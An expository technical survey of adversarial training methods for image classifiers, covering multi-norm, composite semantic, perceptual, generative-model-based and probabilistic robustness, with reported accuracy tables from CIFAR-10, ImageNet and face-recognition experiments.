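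The main CIFAR-10 test with semantic changes used two kinds of perturbation: pixel changes of up to 4/255, and shifts of up to 3 pixels with rotations of up to 30 degrees. A network trained only on pixel changes had 71.0% accuracy under them, but 8.7% when the attacker could choose either kind for each image. A network trained only on rotations and shifts had 0% accuracy under pixel changes. A network trained with the max strategy had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker could choose, which is far above 8.7% and about five points below the first network's accuracy under pixel changes alone.

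Some loss may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for artificial data like the earlier example with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. In that example, an attacker who makes a small change to every feature can reverse the weak features but not the strong one. An attacker with an $L_1$ budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can move the sum of the weak ones, about 300, by only 2. A classifier that relies on either kind of feature therefore resists only one of the two attackers. For every classifier, the average of the two error rates is at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They prove a similar, slightly weaker result for pixel changes combined with rotations and shifts, which can move the strong feature away from the position the classifier relies on.

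Training on several norms can also bring back gradient masking. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ changes together. The networks learned the same thresholds that Mądry and colleagues had found, which output zero for any dark pixel. An $L_1$ or $L_2$ attacker could push a pixel past the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so it doesn't show that this would work. Attacks that use no gradients cut accuracy to about 50%.

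The computation both strategies require grows in proportion to the number of kinds of change. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* later introduced multi steepest descent, which builds a single attack using the most damaging norm at each step. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) instead sends each image to a suitable mixture of specialized sub-networks. On CIFAR-100, it classifies 18.2% of images correctly under all three norms, compared with 15.2% for multi steepest descent. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the figures are 39.7% and 35.8%. Robustness to three norms at once is evidently still hard to achieve, and these figures don't cover semantic changes.

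### Combining changes in one image

An attacker can combine a rotation with pixel noise on the same image. Tramèr and Boneh tested this by letting the attacker use part of the rotation budget and the remaining share of the pixel budget. The accuracy of the network trained with the max strategy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%, even though its training had included both rotations and pixel noise.

Hsiung and colleagues therefore train on composite changes, applied one after another at up to full strength. Hsiung and colleagues' *Supplementary Material* gives the ranges:

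| Change | Range |
|---|---|
| Hue | The whole color wheel |
| Saturation | Multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | −10 to 10 degrees |
| Brightness | −0.2 to 0.2 added |
| Contrast | Multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| $L_\infty$ pixel changes | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet |

The order of brightness and contrast changes affects the result. For a pixel value of 0.5, a brightness change of 0.2 and a contrast factor of 1.3, applying brightness first gives $(0.5+0.2)\times1.3=0.91$, while applying contrast first gives $0.5\times1.3+0.2=0.85$. The difference is about 15/255, nearly twice the usual pixel budget.

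Six changes can be applied in 720 different orders, so the attack uses gradients to search for a good one. It keeps a table of weights with a row for each place in the sequence and a column for each change. It builds a blended image by applying the weighted average of all the changes at each place. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights shows which change would do more damage at which place. After each update, the attack rescales the table so that every row and column adds up to 1, and picks the best order in which each change appears once. Compared with using a random order, this search raised the attack success rate by an average of 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on ImageNet.

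Generalized adversarial training starts from a network already trained on $L_\infty$ changes, because training from scratch was unstable. The table compares ResNet-50 networks.

| Training | Clean | Hue alone | Five semantic changes | All six changes | AutoAttack, $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 81.8% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $L_\infty$ only | 87.0% | 70.8% | 21.3% | 3.7% | 49.2% |
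| Composite | 82.1% | 80.6% | 66.6% | 21.8% | 41.9% |
| **ImageNet** | | | | | |
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 50.9% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $L_\infty$ only | 62.4% | 38.1% | 9.0% | 2.8% | 28.9% |
| Composite | 60.0% | 51.0% | 38.9% | 11.8% | 20.9% |

Compared with $L_\infty$ training, composite training tripled accuracy under the five semantic changes on CIFAR-10 and quadrupled it on ImageNet. But it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by seven to eight points, even though the training included pixel changes.

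Under semantic changes alone, the networks in the $L_\infty$ rows did worse than ordinary ones. This is more surprising, because norm-ball training had improved robustness to most of Kang and colleagues' unforeseen attacks. A plausible reason for the difference is that their warps and snow have many adjustable values and so behave somewhat like pixel attacks. A hue shift or a rotation has only one such value, and ordinary networks already tolerate most of these changes.

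The hue column probably overstates robustness. The attack's ten-step search fooled the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on 14.4% of the images the network had classified correctly, about as often as a single random hue shift fooled Hosseini and Poovendran's network. The networks differ, but the search presumably missed errors that a sweep of the whole color wheel would find.

Random color shifts in training had already produced 69.1% accuracy in Hosseini and Poovendran's experiment, which raises the question of whether the worst-case search is needed. Hsiung and colleagues tested this by applying random semantic changes to the training images before running ordinary adversarial training on them. The best such network, a WideResNet-34 that started from TRADES, reached 47.5% accuracy under the five semantic changes, compared with 8.1% for TRADES alone and 67.8% for composite training. Random variation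 therefore accounted for most of the gain, and searching for the worst case added another 20 points.

Searching for the order of the changes during training helped less. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy under all six changes by three points but lengthened training from about 16 to 28 hours on eight graphics processors. On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues used random orders, and training still took about three days on 64 processors.

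### Perceptual adversarial training

All these methods require a list of changes. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to avoid one by allowing any change that people would not notice. Since no formula describes what people notice, they used a distance called LPIPS, which compares two images by their effect inside a neural network:

$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2.$$

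Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of the network's internal activations for image $x$, rescaled so that no layer dominates. Perceptual adversarial training uses the usual min-max objective but defines $\mathcal{S}$ as the set of all images within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original.

To check whether LPIPS distance matches human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of images for one second each and asked whether they were the same. The roughly 14,000 answers covered seven attacks at three strengths. How often people noticed an attack correlated strongly with its average LPIPS distance ($r=0.94$). LPIPS gives similar distances to a warp and a recoloring that people find equally noticeable, whereas pixel norms give very different ones, so a single LPIPS budget can cover both.

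The next table shows results on 100 ImageNet classes. The union column gives the share of images that the model classifies correctly under all five of these attacks: $L_\infty$, $L_2$, JPEG, the StAdv warp and the ReColorAdv color function. The last column gives accuracy under Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest attack that bounds perturbations by LPIPS distance.

| Training | Clean | Color function | Warp | Union of five | Perceptual attack |
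|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $L_\infty$ | 81.7% | 37.5% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| $L_2$ | 75.3% | 31.2% | 22.8% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Color functions | 90.1% | 69.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Warps | 77.1% | 2.9% | 65.3% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| One of the five at random | 78.6% | 32.5% | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.1% | 51.3% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

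The perceptual network had trained on none of the five attacks, yet its union accuracy was more than twice the next best. Training on one semantic change can fail to protect against another. In the color and warp rows, each network did well on the attack it had trained on and almost completely failed on the other.

On CIFAR-10, perceptual training has a smaller advantage. The max strategy, applied to four attacks, reached a union accuracy of 21.4% and a clean accuracy of 84.0%. One version of perceptual training reached 21.9% union accuracy and 82.4% clean accuracy in a quarter of the training time. Another reached 27.8% union accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 71.6%.

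The last column shows a more serious problem, which is that perceptual training barely protects the network against the strongest attack that uses the same distance as the training. One reason may be that Laidlaw and colleagues trained with a faster, weaker version of that attack. Another may be that the set is too large for a network of this size to handle. Either way, putting a broader $\mathcal{S}$ in the training objective does not guarantee that the network becomes robust to everything in it.

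Perceptual training also leaves out changes that people notice but that do not alter the label. Turning a red car green, for example, is an obvious change, so it lies outside a set meant to contain only unnoticeable ones. Hsiung and colleagues tested one of the perceptually trained CIFAR-10 networks under their five semantic changes, and it scored 17.5%, compared with 44.2% for an ordinary network.

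### Every set has an outside

Zhang and colleagues, whose diffusion attack combines a classifier's loss with a generative model, argue that this problem will keep recurring. Adversarial training works, they say, largely because the defender knows in advance what the attack will look like. A defender who anticipates their attack could train on its images, but an attacker could then switch to a different attack. They compare this cycle to rock-paper-scissors. They add that training on every known attack is not an easy solution, because training data too far from the original images usually lowers accuracy on the original task.

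The objection is correct in principle. An attacker can search for adversarial examples among any label-preserving images that the perturbation set omits, but a set that is too large trains the network to give wrong answers, as happened with large norm balls.

But an image outside $\mathcal{S}$ won't necessarily fool the network, because robustness may carry over to it. The perceptual network scored 51.3% under warps it had never trained on, which contradicts the strongest form of the objection. In many applications the defender can also list the changes that matter. For example, a car's camera will encounter fog, glare and tilted signs far more often than a purple road.

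Training against more attacks can reduce robustness to others. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, assembled 21 attacks, 17 of them semantic, including snow, fog, blur and hue shifts. They took an $L_\infty$-trained CIFAR-10 network, trained it briefly on one attack after another, and measured how each round changed its accuracy under the others. In total, the losses outweighed the gains. Training on norm-bounded attacks helped against most semantic ones, but training on semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-bounded attacks.

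Wang and colleagues' remedy runs only one attack per training step instead of all 21. It favors attacks whose loss has been falling quickly and whose use seems to help against the others, but it occasionally tries neglected ones. They report better overall robustness than earlier methods that pick attacks at random. Because they tested on the attacks used in training, this is evidence that training on a long list of attacks is workable, but it does not address Zhang and colleagues' objection.

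A similar problem arises with language models. Developers can train a model to handle a set of adversarial prompts, but text has no obvious norm ball, since a request can keep its meaning when every word is rewritten or reverse it when one word changes. Robustness to the training prompts therefore does not guarantee robustness to reworded ones, so testers have to measure how well it transfers, as they do with images.

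### Letting a generative model define the set

A generative model can describe changes that nobody has written down as a formula. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) trains one on pairs of original and altered images. The model $G$ takes an image and a short code $z$ and produces an altered version, and the set of allowed changes is

$$\mathcal{S}(x)=\{G(x,z):\|z\|_2\le\varepsilon\}.$$

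A norm ball again limits the perturbation, but it applies to the code instead of the pixels. A small change to the code can alter the lighting of the whole scene.

*StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to face recognition, where the system compares a new photograph with one on file. The attack finds the code $l$ from which an image generator, StyleGAN3, reproduces the new photograph. It then searches for a change $\delta$ to this code, within a set length, that minimizes the system's similarity score between the generated face and the photograph on file. The edits can alter age, expression or pose. The attack is about 9.5 times faster than DiffPrivate, the strongest earlier attack, and a shortened version is fast enough to use in training.

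This training raised robust accuracy by up to 28.6% against the attack it was based on, while defenses designed for other attacks raised it by at most 6.0%. Against DiffPrivate, a diffusion-based attack not used in training, the gain was as high as 46.3%. Some of that gain may be ordinary norm-ball robustness rather than generalization to an unseen semantic attack, because *StyleAT* also trains on small pixel changes and DiffPrivate evidently relies partly on fine pixel noise. Shapira and colleagues found that JPEG compression, which mostly removes such noise, sharply weakens DiffPrivate.

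A learned set still excludes every image the generator cannot produce. It can also be too large, so Shapira and colleagues have to keep the limit on $\delta$ small enough that people still recognize the same person, which only people can confirm.

### Training for the average case

The worst case may be the wrong objective when nobody is attacking. Suppose a network recognizes a road sign at every angle from −10 to 10 degrees except between 9.9 and 10. Worst-case accuracy counts this sign as a failure, even though the network is right 99.5% of the time if all angles are equally likely.

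Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, aim for the second figure. They define probabilistic robustness as the chance that the network classifies a randomly altered image correctly, where a distribution $p$ describes how likely each alteration is:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\Pr_{x'\sim p(\cdot|x)}\big[\text{the network classifies }x'\text{ correctly}\big].$$

Computing this probability exactly is impractical, so the method trains the network to raise a lower bound on it. Unlike standard adversarial training, it draws altered images at random, favoring ones that are both close to the original and harmful. It also weights each image in proportion to $e^{-\beta L}$, where $L$ is the image's loss, so that images with very high loss count for less.

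| Network and training | Clean | Accuracy under PGD | Probabilistic robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, PGD | 82.0% | 45.8% | 77.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, probabilistic | 82.4% | 32.5% | 80.6% |
| WideResNet-50-2, CIFAR-100, PGD | 49.6% | 24.0% | 59.0% |
| WideResNet-50-2, CIFAR-100, probabilistic | 50.0% | 17.3% | 67.1% |

The last column uses the largest noise level tested, where the gains were greatest. At half that level, the CIFAR-10 networks differed by only 0.3 points. The weighting seems less important than the theory implies. With the suggested $\beta=0.001$, an image with a loss of 5 gets a weight just 0.5% lower than one with a loss of 0. Without weighting, the method still kept more than half of its improvement over PGD training on both networks in the table.

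A defender should not make this trade against an attacker who can keep trying, because such an attacker can exploit even rare failures. For natural variation, such as changing light or a tilted camera, the average is a more sensible goal. The experiments do not yet test this use, because they set the distribution $p$ to Gaussian pixel noise. In principle, $p$ could describe realistic lighting and angles, or come from a generative model like the one lead author Andi Zhang had already used to build semantic attacks.
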